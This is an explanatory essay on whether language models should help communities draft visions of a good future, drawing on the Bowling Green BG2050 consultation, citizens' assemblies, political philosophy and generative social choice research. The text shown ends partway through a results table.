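# Should AI systems help draft visions of a good future for society?

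## What a vision of a good future is and where AI can enter its drafting

In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and surrounding Warren County posted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future on a website and voted on one another's ideas. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the ideas into topics. Local volunteers and a consultancy used that material and their own discussions to produce a shared vision for 2050, which they gave to the county government in April 2026. The vision appears in Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026).

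Cities, pollsters, citizens' assemblies and foresight teams (staff who think about the long term) now use language models, AI systems that produce text, for this kind of work. Some use the models only to translate or sort, while others have them write the statement of the shared ideal. Supporters expect many more people to be able to take part. Critics fear that visions from different places will become more alike, that the companies behind the models will influence what communities ask for, and that residents will have less reason to accept the result. How far each point applies depends a good deal on which task the model does.

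### Visions, forecasts and scenarios

A vision is a public statement of a future that a group considers desirable. The drafters in Bowling Green wrote that growth should happen "for us, not to us", and they listed seven values they want the area to keep, including "welcoming" and "family oriented". The same document also contains a forecast, which is a claim about what is likely. The local chamber of commerce projects that the county's population will grow from about 150,000 at the end of 2025 to 233,000 by 2050. A census can prove the forecast wrong but not the vision, though people may find the vision empty, unfair or out of reach.

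Forecasters mostly extend past trends, assuming that the underlying system will keep working as it does now. That assumption becomes less reliable over decades, which is one reason British civil servants have a manual for a different approach, the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). Its central tool is the scenario, a story of how the present could develop into one of several possible futures, desirable or not. Participants list the forces that drive change, pick those that matter most and have the least certain outcomes, and use two of them as axes. They then write a story for each of the four resulting quadrants. In a project on how British society might look by 2050, one axis ran from low to high growth and technical progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The team gave the four scenarios names such as "Slow Lane Society"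 and "Atomised Society". The manual warns facilitators against giving an attractive name to the scenario they prefer.

Visioning is not neutral in that way. Participants imagine that they have already succeeded, describe what they achieved and who benefited, compare their descriptions, and keep what they agree on as the core of the vision. They then look at the present and list the steps in between. However, the Government Office for Science recommends that the group work through a set of scenarios before it starts on its vision, and the team can use ready-made ones to save time. The person or AI model that wrote the scenarios may therefore influence the vision before anyone starts drafting it.

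### Who drafts visions, and why the wording matters

Planners and officials have written many of the visions that governments adopt, but other people have always produced visions too. Political parties put them in manifestos, such as the British Labour Party's *Let Us Face the Future* (1945). Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described Boston in the year 2000. General Motors built a model of a motorway-laced America of 1960 for the 1939 New York World's Fair. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about the future of AI, written by the investor Marc Andreessen, a research institute that warns of human extinction, and another that puts present-day harms first. Neither Andreessen nor the institutes had a public mandate to speak for anyone else.

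Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the relation between technology and politics, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for pictures of the future that take hold in this way. Their first case was nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, as Nerlich (2015) recounts. According to Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne in *Shaping the future*, the concept at first dealt with national projects and national identity. In 2015 Jasanoff widened it to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", in which advances in science and technology make a certain form of social life attainable. Ministries, laws and budgets stabilize such a vision by keeping it in place, and people perform it in speeches, exhibitions and building programmes.

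Such an imaginary affects what gets built because it steers money and rules towards some options and makes others look unrealistic. Oldenburg and Papyshev draw on earlier work on AI policy in China, the United States, France and Germany, which described how a government that has invested in a promised future becomes locked in, because it needs returns on the investment and needs to keep its promise. Their own comparison uses one text from each camp, so it shows the assumptions in those texts but does not measure their effect on any law. In Bowling Green, the vision document is directly linked to what gets built, at least on paper, because it is the basis for the county's new comprehensive plan, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

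A newly drafted vision becomes an imaginary if institutions adopt it and people keep repeating it, and by then its wording is hard to change.

### How a language model is trained, and where its developer's choices enter

A developer trains a language model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, puts the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at around 500 billion words, which would take a person about 56,000 years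 to read.

After this stage, a model imitates the kinds of text it was trained on, and would continue a racist pamphlet just as it would a city charter. So the developer trains it further, using a method called "reinforcement learning from human feedback". People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Developers also add guardrails, which block certain kinds of output.

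Each of these steps involves choices that can affect a vision. The model's developer selects the texts and languages, hires the raters and writes their instructions, and decides which subjects the guardrails close off. A second company may then build a tool on top of the model and give it standing instructions on how many topics to produce, what tone to take, and whether to keep a view that only a few people hold. Developer influence is the effect on a vision of all such choices by the company that built the model or the tool. A city can ask its supplier for the tool's standing instructions, but the choices made in building the model are harder to trace. Sharoff notes that no full description of the training data exists for the later GPT models.

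Sharoff also argues that current models, unlike human writers, have no purpose of their own in writing, but readers still treat the text as if somebody meant it. This matters especially for visions, because readers will take a sentence such as "we want our children to be able to stay here" as a wish whether or not anyone holds it.

### Deliberation and the citizens' assembly

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before they judge together. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it by four features: participants give reasons, respond to one another, have the same opportunity to speak, and stay civil. Polls lack this exchange, and so do websites where people can only post statements and vote on them, no matter how many people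 take part.

The best-developed form of public deliberation is the citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lot to mirror the population learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 733 assemblies and similar deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that helps governments run assemblies.

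A public authority starts an assembly by setting a question and promising to respond to the answer. A separate organisation runs the process. According to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, the organisers send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to randomly chosen people. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that the final group matches the community in gender, age, place of residence and social position. A local assembly may have 25 to 40 members, and a national one 100 or more. Members meet for at least four full days, and national assemblies have often taken 15 to 25 days.

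Assembly members first study a briefing pack of 50 to 200 pages and question experts, including some they choose themselves. They then weigh options in small groups and as a full assembly. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes drafting in rounds, in which small groups write recommendations, the whole assembly reviews them, and the authority may ask for clearer language. A recommendation enters the final report if 75 to 80 per cent of members vote for it. Members then hand the report to the authority in person.

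Scotland used a citizens' assembly to draft a national vision without AI. Its 104 members met over eight weekends between October 2019 and December 2020, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, and the first of their three questions was "What kind of country are we seeking to build?" Recruiters found members through interviews at random households instead of by post. The third weekend's theme came from one of the most popular statements from the first weekend, about a sustainable country. The members drafted and voted on the vision in October 2020. Their January 2021 report contained ten vision statements and 60 recommendations, and Parliament debated it the next month.

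The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* says that assembly members should have the final say over the wording, and DemocracyNext repeats the rule. But DemocracyNext also lists, in a single item, digital tools that transcribe discussions, summarise them and "draw recommendations". Transcribing only records what members said, whereas a tool that draws recommendations has begun to do the assembly's own work.

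### Five roles for AI, in order of rising influence

Behrendt and colleagues catalogued 36 tasks that AI could perform in online political discussion and grouped them by function, which puts translation under the same heading as automatic moderation. For drafting visions, ranking tasks by how much influence the AI has is more useful. The tasks below rank higher as the model supplies more of the content and as people have less of their own to check it against.

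1. Translating and transcribing. The model carries a person's words into another language, into writing or into simpler terms. An EU-funded project, iDem, used a model to rewrite a sentence on life expectancy in Scotland for people who struggle with official prose, so that "males" became "boys". The original remains available for comparison, though even here the model rounded 76.8 years to 77.

2. Sorting and summarising. The model groups many contributions and describes each group. On the results page of What Could BG Be?, the Bowling Green consultation, 330 ideas sit under "Entertainment Venues & Activities", and short AI-written summaries, with a label that identifies them as such, describe the topics. Few readers will go back through hundreds of ideas to see what a summary left out.

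3. Proposing wording for a group. Here the model drafts a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts one from the members' written opinions and revises it after their criticism. People still judge the text, but they start from the model's sentences.

4. Generating ideas or scenarios. The model adds content that no participant offered. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) shows a sample matrix with one axis for whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and another for whether nations are open or closed. A foresight team could give a model those two axes and ask for the four stories. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI in this field should complement the judgment of policymakers and not replace it.

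5. Standing in for absent people. The model speaks for those who are not in the room, such as residents who declined the invitation or people not yet born. Assemblies already do something similar without AI when, as DemocracyNext suggests, they appoint some members to represent future generations. With AI, a planner might instruct a model to answer as a tenant in 2050. No such tenant can object that the answer is wrong.

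The order of tasks on the ladder is approximate. A careless translation can do more damage than a group statement that forty people review line by line, and one tool may perform tasks on several rungs in an afternoon. A task's position also does not indicate how well a model performs it.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether AI should do any of these jobs comes from several disciplines, and much disagreement arises because people use evidence from one discipline to answer a question that belongs to another.

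| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Which values are at stake and what follows from them | How often the hoped-for or feared effect occurs |
| Formal theory | What a method for choosing statements guarantees if its assumptions hold | Whether real models and real residents meet the assumptions |
| Controlled experiments | Whether AI help causes a difference, since chance decides who receives it | Whether the effect lasts, or appears when a real decision depends on it |
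| Measurements of model output | How varied or slanted the texts are | Whether readers adopt the pattern |
| Deployed projects | That a government can run the process, and what it did with the result | What would have happened without AI |
| Field trials | How members and facilitators use a tool in real work | Whether a handful of groups is typical |
| Scenario studies | What AI adds to a team's stories, and how closely simulated citizens match real ones | Whether the stories improve decisions |
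| Surveys | Who says they would take part or accept the result | What they do when the invitation arrives |

Sharoff compares two studies that illustrate the difference. In the Habermas Machine experiment, people in Britain judged statements that a model had written. In the other study, researchers asked 1,850 people in Germany about the use of AI in deliberation but showed them no AI output. The British study is evidence about the quality of the text, and the German one about who would turn up to read it. The results could be favourable on one question and unfavourable on the other.

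The age of a study also matters. The Habermas Machine experiment ran in April and May 2023, on a model that developers have since far surpassed. Findings from that time about poor prose or missed arguments may no longer hold. Findings about whether people want AI to do the drafting at all depend less on the model, though they can change as people get used to AI doing it.

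## Arguments for and against letting AI help

Philosophical arguments go out of date more slowly than experiments because they depend much more on what a vision is for than on how good current models are. Three of the main arguments favour letting AI help and three oppose it. Each has at least one premise that philosophers cannot settle on their own, and most apply very differently to a model that translates than to one that writes the vision.

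### Inclusion

A vision should state what a community wants, but the published version leaves out the wishes of residents who cannot spare the time or money to take part, do not speak the official language, or find writing hard. Language models lower these barriers by translating, turning speech into text, and putting official documents into simpler words. Supporters conclude that using them will bring the vision closer to what the community's members want.

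Few people dispute the facts about exclusion. AI can help a member of a citizens' assembly with the briefing pack, though not with the days of meetings. It is doubtful whether AI can reliably work out what a person means from their words. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) distinguishes three levels of this task. Models commonly translate literal content well and can sometimes imitate local ways of arguing. They are far less reliable with political concepts that do not match those in the English-language texts that dominate their training.

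Zaghouani cites fieldwork in Senegal, where Wolof speakers use the word "demokaraasi" more to mean solidarity and collective security than a choice between candidates. A model that translates it as "democracy" might classify a plea for neighbours to look after one another under electoral reform. The speaker would then count as included in the consultation, even though the record misstates what they wanted.

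Zaghouani gives an example of such mistakes but does not measure how often current models make them. A town can guard against them by translating the summary back and asking some of the speakers whether it is right. A harder problem is that making participation easier may mostly attract residents who already come to every meeting.

The argument that AI can help include more people is strongest for translating and transcribing. It also supports using AI to sort comments, because a town that invites thousands of them needs some way to read them. It gives much less support to letting a model write the vision, and none to using a model to stand in for absent residents, because the residents it simulates still haven't taken part.

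### Fishkin's trilemma

In *When the People Speak*, the political scientist James Fishkin describes three goals for public decisions. Participation means that many people take part, political equality that everyone's view has the same weight, and deliberation that people weigh reasons before they judge. Institutions that achieve two of these tend to lose the third, a problem Fishkin calls a trilemma. An election has mass participation and equal votes, but most voters spend little time on the reasons. A citizens' assembly combines equality with deliberation, since everyone has a fair chance of being selected by lottery, but very few people take part. An open public meeting may combine participation with deliberation, but people with free time, confidence or an organisation behind them do most of the talking.

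Part of the problem is that large groups don't have time to hear from everyone. If 40 assembly members each speak for two minutes, the round takes 80 minutes. With 10,000 residents, it would take about 333 hours, or two weeks without a break. The organisers could split the residents into 1,000 tables of ten, but somebody would then have to combine the tables' conclusions, and that person would have far more influence than anyone at a table.

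Supporters of AI argue that the trilemma comes from limits on how much people can hear, read and combine, and that language models can lift those limits. A model could merge the conclusions of ten tables at a time, send each merged text back to the tables for correction, and repeat. Three rounds would reduce 1,000 texts to one.

However, this saves reading time for the staff, not the residents. Each resident still exchanges reasons with only nine people and encounters the other 9,990 through text written by a model. That may be enough if the purpose of deliberation is to get good arguments into the final document, but if the purpose is for people to change their minds after hearing from someone unlike themselves, the mix of people at each table matters more than the merging. Whether residents have an equal say also depends on the model. If it interprets dialect less accurately than standard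 English, some residents will have less say, and nobody at the tables would notice.

AI may ease the trilemma but doesn't remove it. The argument supports using AI to sort, and also to propose wording as long as the tables can really correct the merged text. AI doesn't reduce self-selection, but organisers can do so by inviting people by lot.

### Imagination

A group can choose only among options that someone has proposed. People in one community share a history and many habits, so they are likely to overlook the same possibilities. A language model is trained on texts from many places and periods, so it can offer options that nobody in the group would have thought of.

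In *Where there is no vision, the people perish*, Ruth Levitas (2017), a British sociologist who studies utopias, writes that people's social and historical circumstances heavily shape what they can imagine, though they never wholly determine it. The same is true of models, because people in particular circumstances wrote the training texts and rated the answers. A model might also suggest an idea that is new to one town, then suggest it to a hundred others. The first town would benefit, but the towns' visions would become more alike.

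Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, argues instead that a small elite pictures the future of AI from a very narrow set of fictions, and that everyone else should start producing their own pictures. The organisers of a workshop in Montreal collected "prompts", meaning questions or ideas that spark people's creativity, often from sources with little connection to technology. The column is a polemic and offers no evidence that such workshops lead to more varied futures. But it suggests that a model could instead supply the questions and leave the residents to answer them.

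Timing probably matters too, because members who see a model's list first may stop looking for ideas of their own. If they write their own list first, they can then use the model to look for gaps. In either case, the argument only justifies adding options, and the group still needs a way to choose among them.

### Authorship

The argument from authorship is the most direct objection to letting AI write a vision:

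1. A vision can guide a community only if the members regard its values as their own.
2. Values become people's own when people work them out, by reflecting and by arguing with one another.
3. If a model supplies the vision, people skip that work.
4. The vision is therefore not theirs, even if they would have reached the same words by themselves.

Better models would not resolve this objection, because even if a model perfectly predicted what a town would decide after a year of debate, the town would not have had the debate.

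The argument's strength depends partly on an old dispute in moral philosophy. Moral realists think there are facts about how people should live that hold whatever anyone believes. A realist could welcome an AI that discovered such facts, and treat public discussion as a slower way to find them. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, and many of them think people construct their values through discussion, which leaves nothing for an AI to discover in advance. But realists also have some reason to worry, because people who receive their values from outside may not feel attached to them or act on them.

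The second premise is too strong. Most people get their first values from parents, school or religion, and make those values their own later by living with them. Assembly members vote for many sentences that someone else wrote. It seems enough that people have a real chance to understand a text and to change or refuse it. A community could even decide, after discussion, to defer to a model on some question, as it already defers to engineers about bridges, and that decision would be its own.

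On this reading, the argument supports using AI for translation, since people who can speak in their own language have more say over the text. It counts against having AI draft a group statement if members accept the first draft because it reads well. If that becomes routine, they may also lose the skill of drafting. The argument counts most against AI that stands in for people, because those people have worked out nothing themselves and cannot refuse.

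### Agreement and the reasons behind it

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave an influential account of why agreement matters. He argued that a moral norm is valid if everyone concerned could agree to it after examining together whether it is equally in everyone's interest (Habermas 1998). In his view, such an agreement expresses people's reason, because they convince one another while knowing that they may be wrong, and their freedom, because they make the rules they will live under.

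Critics of AI drafting can argue that if agreement counts because of the reasoning behind it, approval without that reasoning counts for much less. A model can produce a text that people approve of without ever having exchanged reasons with each other, so on this view high approval does not make the text legitimate.

If a norm only has to be one that people *could* agree to, perhaps a good enough model could work out which norms qualify. Habermas rejected a similar shortcut in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, in which a single thinker tests a rule by asking whether everyone could follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes this as a contrast between "dialogical" morality, based on real discussion, and "monological" morality, based on one person's reasoning. A model that predicts agreement is in the position of Kant's lone thinker, though with more data.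 Better predictions reduce the risk of error, but the people concerned still haven't freely decided for themselves.

Habermas's standard has limits. The same passage separates strict duties from values, which are worth striving for but less binding, and a vision consists mostly of values. A county can be called "family oriented" without worldwide agreement. The standard becomes more relevant when a vision starts to bind people, as in Warren County, where the vision is the basis for a comprehensive plan.

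It may also set too high a standard for politics. *Justice, Peace and Compromise* (Zanetti, 2011) describes compromise as people accepting an option they do not fully believe in because they have argued, remain unconvinced, and must decide without further delay. Zanetti asks whether it is realistic to expect much else in a society with many conflicting moral views. If not, using a model to find wording everyone can live with is an ordinary part of politics.

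But people who compromise need to know what they have given up. Suppose half of a group wants new housing, the other half wants to keep the fields, and a model proposes "growth that respects our character". Everyone may vote for it because each half reads it differently. Neither half has convinced the other or compromised, and the dispute will return with the first planning application. Human drafters write such sentences too, but a model can quickly test many versions and select the one with the widest appeal. A group can protect itself by publishing the remaining disagreements next to the statement, with the reasons on each side. Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), arguing that finding consensus automatically, without contact between people, is not deliberation at all.

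### Utopia as an exercise

Levitas thinks most utopias are hypotheses about how a different society might work, and that critics misread them as plans. In *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society*, Levitas (2007) argues that utopia is dangerous mainly when people treat it as a goal instead of a method. The method has three parts. In the "architectural" part, people imagine the institutions of another society in concrete terms. In the "archaeological" part, they identify the ideal societies that existing policies assume without describing. For example, Levitas (2013) argues in *Utopia as Method* that public talk about meritocracy and growth implies a society that is neither sustainable nor fair. The "ontological" part concerns what a utopia assumes about human beings and what is good for them.

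One argument against using AI is that imagining a better society is valuable mostly for what it does for the people who imagine it. They see the present from a distance, and they may come to want different things, which the French philosopher Miguel Abensour called "the education of desire". If a model does the imagining for a town, the residents miss this and get only the finished vision, which is the least valuable part of the exercise.

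However, Abensour was writing about *News from Nowhere*, a novel by William Morris. Its readers had not invented that society, but could still learn to want differently by thinking and feeling their way into it. A text by someone else can therefore educate desire, and the argument doesn't depend on the writer being human. But people cannot leave the criticism to others. Levitas quotes H. G. Wells, who thought the proper method of sociology was to create utopias and undertake "their exhaustive criticism". On this view, a model could write three different futures for a town as long as the residents then criticized them thoroughly.

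Morris admitted that any utopia partly expresses its author's temperament, and readers who know that he was a craftsman and a socialist can allow for that. It is much harder to allow for the preferences of the company raters who helped train a model.

AI may be better suited to uncovering the assumptions in existing plans (the archaeological part) than to designing a new society (the architectural part). A planning department could give a model its last ten strategies and ask what kind of resident they were written for. The answer might be someone who owns a car and works regular hours. People can check that answer against the documents, and they would still have to debate whether to keep planning for that resident.

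### Whether anyone should draft a blueprint

The arguments so far assume that a community has good reason to describe its ideal future. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who wrote against both fascism and communism, thought that doing so could be dangerous. In *Utopia and Violence* (1948), he first sets out the utopians' reasoning. They argue that an action is rational only in relation to an end, so political action can be rational only once people have settled their ultimate end. On this view, politics must begin with a blueprint of the ideal society.

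Popper accepts that rational action needs ends, but denies that it needs an ultimate end. He argues that science cannot choose between ultimate ends, so supporters of rival blueprints for society will behave like members of rival religions. An ideal society also takes decades to build, so its builders must keep the same aim while people's wishes change, which they can do only by suppressing criticism. In his 1940 lecture *Ideal and reality in society*, Popper adds that rulers who discourage complaints cannot find out whether their measures work.

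Popper's alternative is to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, one institution at a time, so that mistakes stay small and people can correct them. He thought people agree about evils more easily, because those who suffer can describe them, whereas ideal goods "cannot be discussed, only proclaimed from the housetops". Scotland's assembly is some evidence against this last claim, since its members discussed ideal goods and agreed on a vision. Evils may still be easier to agree on, and people may agree on ideals mainly when the wording is broad.

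Popper mainly opposed the reconstruction of a whole society by a central power. He allowed in the 1940 lecture that a piecemeal reformer "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", so his objection does not apply to a county vision that residents can criticise and revise. But his argument does favour some uses of AI over others. A model that sorts complaints can help officials find the evils that people suffer, but if its summary omits awkward complaints, officials will be as badly informed as Popper's rulers. A model that writes a complete and fluent description of an ideal society in a minute makes it easier to mistake a well-written plan for a workable one.

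The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected to a single blueprint for a different reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for all of them. He thought the best arrangement was a framework, a minimal state within which people can form and leave communities. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, calls this a "meta-utopia" because it has room for many utopias. Nozick also contrasted designing one best society with filtering, in which people try many societies and abandon those that fail them. An AI model could suggest more societies to try, but only people who live in a community can find out whether it suits them. And if most communities draft their ideals with the same few models, people will have less variety to choose from.

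Nozick's framework is weak for local visions because leaving is hard. A tenant with a job and two children at school cannot easily move away when the neighbours prefer another future. A county also needs one road plan, and the framework does not help residents decide what that plan should include.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a middle way in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. MacAskill shares Popper's distrust of ideal end states, since each generation's perfect society has tended to look terrible to its descendants. But MacAskill thinks solving urgent problems one at a time will not be enough when many huge problems arrive together, because that approach gives no way to rank them. For example, it offers no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to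 gain wisdom and security.

MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see the point of a good education, MacAskill suggests that a society can pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. It can also keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win over time.

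The list is less neutral than it looks because it starts with material abundance. Levitas separates prosperity, in the sense of thriving, from economic growth, and doubts that growth can continue within ecological limits. So people who disagree about what a good future is may also disagree about the waystation. MacAskill calls the list provisional, which leaves room for that disagreement.

A town can apply MacAskill's idea by asking whether a use of AI leaves later choices open. Sorting comments with AI keeps them open if the town saves the originals, because residents can sort them again in ten years with a better tool or different questions. An AI-written vision keeps them open only if people can trace the sources of its sentences and have a set date for revising it.

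### Input, process and result

People who argue about legitimacy often mean different things by the word. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the result serves people. Vivien Schmidt later added a third kind, which depends on whether the process in between is open, fair and accountable. The inclusion argument is mostly about input, the arguments from authorship and from Habermas are about process, and the imagination argument is about the result. Fishkin's trilemma covers both input and process, which is why increasing participation can weaken deliberation.

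The table lists the likely effect of each AI role on each part of legitimacy. These are judgments drawn from the arguments, not measurements.

| AI's role | Input | Process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating and transcribing | Rises if new people take part | Rises if people understand one another better | Depends on whether meanings survive |
| Sorting and summarising | Rises, because a town can handle more comments | Falls if nobody can trace a summary to its sources | Rises if it reveals problems that officials had missed |
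| Proposing wording | Little change | Falls if members accept the first draft, may rise if they rework it | Clearer text, or text too vague to use |
| Generating ideas or scenarios | Little change | Falls if the model's ideas crowd out the members' own | Rises if the group finds a better option |
| Standing in for absent people | Falls if officials stop inviting the real ones | Falls, because a simulated person cannot refuse | Rises if it alerts the group to a harm it had overlooked |

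Suppose a forty-member town assembly is drafting a vision. The organisers let every resident leave a voice message in any language, and 6,000 do. A model transcribes and translates the messages, sorts them and writes a draft, which the assembly has one weekend to amend. Input legitimacy rises a good deal, because thousands of people have had a say, including some who could never have spoken at a public meeting.

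Having an AI model draft a vision makes the process less legitimate. When a group of forty people writes its own vision, a member who wonders why it contains a certain sentence about housing can ask the person who proposed it. If a model writes the sentence after grouping several hundred messages, there is no proposer to ask, and no member has read all the messages. The draft could be better, for example if it mentions a missing night bus that the forty members would never have thought of, or worse, if it is so general that the council can quote it in support of any decision.

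The town could avoid this trade-off by using the model only to sort the messages. The members would then get the grouped messages, with links to the originals, and write the text themselves. This would keep most of the added input, but the members would need another weekend or two.

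## How to choose statements that represent everyone: the formal theory

A town with 6,000 messages and room for one page has to decide which views to include, whoever writes it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with a similar problem: how to elect a committee that represents all the voters. But voters can only choose among candidates already on the ballot. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of the Brexit referendum, where people could vote for the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but not for a compromise, even if more of them would have supported one. Polis, an open-source website where people post short statements and vote on one another's, has the same limit because it can only select statements that somebody posted.

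Fish and colleagues treat every possible statement as a candidate. Residents cannot rate them all, so a language model does two tasks instead.

The first is writing, in which the model is given a group of people and a number *r* and writes the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. For 100 people and *r* = 100, this is the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible, which usually says only what everyone can accept. With *r* = 20, it is a statement that 20 of them like a lot, whatever the other 80 think.

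The model's second task is to predict how a person would rate a statement they have never seen, given what they have written about the topic.

### One consensus text or a proportional list

Suppose 80 of 100 residents want new housing on the edge of town and 20 want to keep the fields there for farming. If the town publishes a single text, it can call for housing and leave the 20 out, or settle for a vague phrase like "growth that respects our character".

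Several AI systems aim for a single text. The Habermas Machine picks one draft by combining rankings of several, and Polis gives higher scores to statements that all its groups of voters tend to support. Fish and colleagues want a short list instead. With five statements, each would represent 20 people. Four would call for housing, perhaps for different reasons, and the fifth would ask the town to keep the fields. A reader could then see what the minority wants and roughly how large it is.

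The statements in such a list can contradict each other, which is fine in a record of opinion but not in a plan, because the town still has to decide whether to build on the fields. The list is therefore more useful before drafting starts, when an assembly needs to know what residents want.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues call their standard for a fair list "balanced justified representation". Take *n* people and a list of *k* statements. The list meets the standard if there is a way to match each person to one statement, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down where necessary), so that no group of people and no rating level θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

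1. The group has at least *n*/*k* members.
2. There is some possible statement, on the list or not, that every member would rate at θ or higher.
3. Every member rates the statement matched to them below θ.

In the example, *n*/*k* is 20, so any 20 people who agree on a statement have a claim to one of the statements on the list, and a list that leaves them out fails.

"Balanced" refers to the equal shares, which an older standard, justified representation, doesn't require. A list of three statements would satisfy it even if one statement represented two thirds of the population and the other two represented the remaining third, because everyone in the majority likes at least one statement.

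The claim is weaker than it sounds, because a group no longer meets the third condition once a single member has a good enough match. At most 19 members of any like-minded group can get a match worse than θ. In a group of 40, at least 21 members therefore do well, but in a group of exactly 20, only one may. Fish and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, under which a large enough group has a valid complaint whenever all its members prefer the same other statement to their assigned ones. They found a case with six people and three statements in which no list satisfies this rule.

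A group of 19 has no claim. If the town allowed 20 statements instead of five, a group of five would be large enough. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore decides how small a minority can be and still have a claim to a place on it, and the mathematics does not determine what that size should be.

### The algorithm and why it works

For 100 residents and five statements, the procedure runs as follows:

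1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 residents is as high as possible.
2. It predicts how each of the 100 would rate that statement.
3. The program adds the statement to the list, matches the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings to it, and sets those people aside.
4. The program repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

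The theorem is that if the model does both tasks perfectly, the list always satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 4 or higher. The program eventually sets everyone aside, so there is a first round in which it removes one of the 20. All 20 were still there when that round began, so the 20th-highest rating of the group's statement was at least 4. The model wrote the best statement it could, so the new statement's 20th-highest rating was also at least 4. Everyone the program removed in that round therefore rates the new statement at 4 or higher, including the member of the group, so the list has not ignored the group.

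Perfect writing is a demanding assumption, since the model has to find the best of all possible statements for whichever people remain. It also has to consider everyone's opinions at once, which is difficult for a whole city. For large populations, Fish and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the model works from a random sample in each round. The sample size needed depends on the length of the list and the complexity of people's opinions, but not on the size of the population. With sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The guarantee would fail if almost every small group had a statement that only its members liked, but real opinions are unlikely to follow that pattern.

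### Two pilots with people, and tests without them

In the first pilot, in November 2023, 100 US residents described in their own words how far chatbots should adapt their answers to each user, and GPT-4 turned these responses into five statements. The researchers found that GPT-4's statements tended to be "milquetoast" when it wrote for a large group at once, so they also had it write for small clusters of people with similar views. They then kept the candidate statement with the best predicted ratings.

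Another 100 people then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest total rating. Seventy-five people said that their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". But four of the five statements were about privacy or users' control over their data, which 72 of the original participants had mentioned. Because most people agreed on this topic, it was an easy test for a method that is supposed to protect minorities.

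For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues chose abortion policy, which divides Americans much more. They recruited 100 people in proportion to gender and 2020 presidential vote, and removed answers that looked careless or AI-written. Another 100 people rated the resulting five statements, and 84 of them said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". One person gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

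This strong result shows that five statements can cover most people's views even on a hard topic like abortion. It does not show that the algorithm was necessary, because nobody rated a human editor's list for comparison. Each person's score was also for only one of the five statements, so a high score does not mean they liked the whole list.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a word budget in a successor paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. If nine people in ten hold one view, that view gets nine tenths of the words. Boehmer and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three sets of drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. The Bowling Green list was limited to 164 words, or four per person, so the four-word statement "Fund arts education now" needed one supporter and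 the seven-word "Refugees enrich communities and deserve warm welcomes" needed two. Six of the 19 statements in the final list were about traffic.

GPT-4o, rather than anyone in Bowling Green, rated that list. Using a different set of instructions, it estimated on a scale from 1 to 6 how well each person's statement covered what that person had written. The table compares the average scores with those of two simpler methods. In both, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a proportional list in a single request, giving it everyone's texts in one and only the topic in the other.

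| Material | People | Word-budget method | Single request, with the texts | Single request, topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 80 | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control reviews, mostly very low, middling or very high ratings | 80 | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Reviews of a weight-loss drug | 80 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
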